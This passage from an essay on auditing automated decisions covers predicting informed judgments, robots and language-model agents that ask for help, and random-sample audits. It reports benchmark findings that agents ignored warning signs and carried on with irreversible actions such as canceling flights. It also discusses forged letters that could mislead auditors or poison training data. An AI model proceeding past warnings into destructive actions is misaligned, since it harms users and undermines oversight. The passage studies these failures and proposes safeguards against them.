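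More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments. Some questions needed a rough estimate, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Others asked whether a politician's statement was true, which people could research online. For the estimates, each person gave a probability within 15 seconds and could revise it over the next minute, then again over another three minutes. The software had to predict the final, slow judgment, learning mostly from the quick ones. Predicting an informed choice from many uninformed choices and a few reveals is a similar problem.

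The table shows the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the person's actual one:

| Method | Estimates | Estimates, 97% of slow judgments removed | Politics | Politics, 97% of slow judgments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Best method tested | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.127 |

On politics, the best method reduced the error by only about 10%, or 7% when it had few slow judgments to learn from. One of the most accurate methods ignored both the wording of the question and the identity of the person. These scores measure average error, so they don't show whether the software could have identified the cases it was likely to get wrong.

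Evans and colleagues blamed the data for much of this. People's slow judgments were too similar to their quick ones, so there was little to learn about the effect of thinking longer. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, partly because half the participants answered five questions or fewer. With fewer than 2,500 questions of each type, the software couldn't learn which ones people would find difficult. Two team members tried to predict the slow judgments by hand and did about as well as a simple model.

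Ought concluded that it had put in a lot of work, including about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, for "relatively little scientific gain". It postponed further work until it could use data from its factored cognition project. The failure is weak evidence about today's language models, which can make much better use of a question's wording.

### Robots and agents that ask for help

Some recent robots ask for help in a more useful way. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) started with a robot trained on human demonstrations. The robot generates ten possible sequences of movements, and other models predict and describe the outcomes. A language model then estimates which outcome fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option. Conformal prediction turns these estimates into a set of options. The robot acts if the set contains one outcome, asks a question if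 it contains several, and requests a physical correction if it contains only "none of the above".

Suppose the user wants the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. The robot doesn't know whether they are left-handed, so it asks. When moving a cup, the robot needed human input for 6% of its steps on average, counting a question as one step. It needed input for 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when it asked for help whenever several trained networks disagreed.

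Yuan and colleagues aimed for sets that contained every suitable option in at least 85% of cases. A robot's earlier actions affect what it sees later, so the steps of a task are not exchangeable. The team therefore calibrated on whole tasks, using the worst score in each. They also recalibrated after the robot learned from corrections, because its behavior had changed. Developers who retrain a network on new decisions from the clerk would also have to recalibrate.

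The person's behavior can change too. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) presents a robot that detects when its teacher starts acting differently and asks for more feedback. The method's guarantee holds only in the long run.

Language-model agents have been worse at knowing when to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured important details in 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could get each missing detail by asking a simulated person the right question. They completed 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts when given all the details, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask.

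On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. For instance, an agent may not realize that "overall rating" is ambiguous until it finds seven rating columns. A planner that never sees the data may likewise fail to ask because nothing it does see looks wrong. But when Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, including tasks of a type it hadn't trained on.

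An agent doesn't always stop when it sees a problem. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, where the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs. In some tasks, the warning sign appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had received the warning and carried on. Several agents canceled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. The clerk's software should therefore run its checks before it deletes anything, rather than rely on the agent to stop itself.

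### Opening a random sample

None of these checks would reliably catch #4127. To find out how often the rule goes wrong, someone has to open some of the files and compare her informed choice with what the software did or is about to do.

If the clerk and the software would disagree on a share d of all cases, the chance of finding no disagreement in n random files is (1 − d)^n. For d = 1%, this falls below 5% at n = 299. So if the clerk opens about 300 random files and agrees with the software every time, she can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below 1%. If she disagrees once, that upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and she would need a total of 473 files with only that one disagreement to bring it back below 1%.

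At two minutes per file, 300 reveals take 10 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000 files in the forwarding example. With 5% of those files sensitive, she would find about 15 sensitive files, so the audit would almost certainly expose the problem. Rare mistakes are much harder to find. If one draft in 1,000 is a signed agreement, 300 reveals would miss every such draft 74% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 reveals without a disagreement.

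The result applies to future files only if they resemble the sample. An audit from March is weak evidence about files from an office that joins in June, so the clerk should keep opening a few files each week. She also has to sample drafts before the software deletes them, which is a good reason to use a holding folder.

A random sample of all uses will mostly test the decisions the software uses most. To get the same assurance for each of six cached decisions, she would need about 300 reveals per decision, or 1,800 in total. She would find more mistakes per hour by looking mainly at suspicious files, but the share of mistakes in that sample wouldn't match the overall rate unless she corrected for how she chose the files. Terven and colleagues give the same warning about their own review of 150 answers, which they selected by category.

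### When opening files is the problem

If the files were hidden only because there were too many, an audit mainly takes time. If they were hidden for privacy, an audit would require the clerk to read 300 tenants' bank statements and medical letters. The office could instead give the work to people who are already allowed to read them, such as the officer responsible for each tenancy. Each officer would report only whether she agrees with the software, and the clerk would see only the total. A language model running on the office's own computers could also do the reading, but the audit would then measure agreement with the model. People would still have to read some files to find out how often the model is wrong.

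Manipulative content is a greater danger. If one letter in 1,000 could mislead its reader, a sample of 300 revealed letters would include at least one 26% of the time. The office could divide the sample among ten auditors who don't talk to one another and can't change the rules themselves. A misled auditor could then distort at most 30 of the 300 verdicts. This limits the damage to the audit but doesn't protect the auditor, who could still act on the letter elsewhere.

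The office would also have to decide how to interpret disagreements between an auditor and the software. An auditor who reads the forged letter ordering staff to wipe the archive may report that the software was wrong to leave the archive alone. A second person would need to check her reasons, and that person could be fooled by the same letter. Whatever they decide, the developer shouldn't automatically add the auditors' choices to the training data, because the network would learn from content that the office had kept out of its decisions.
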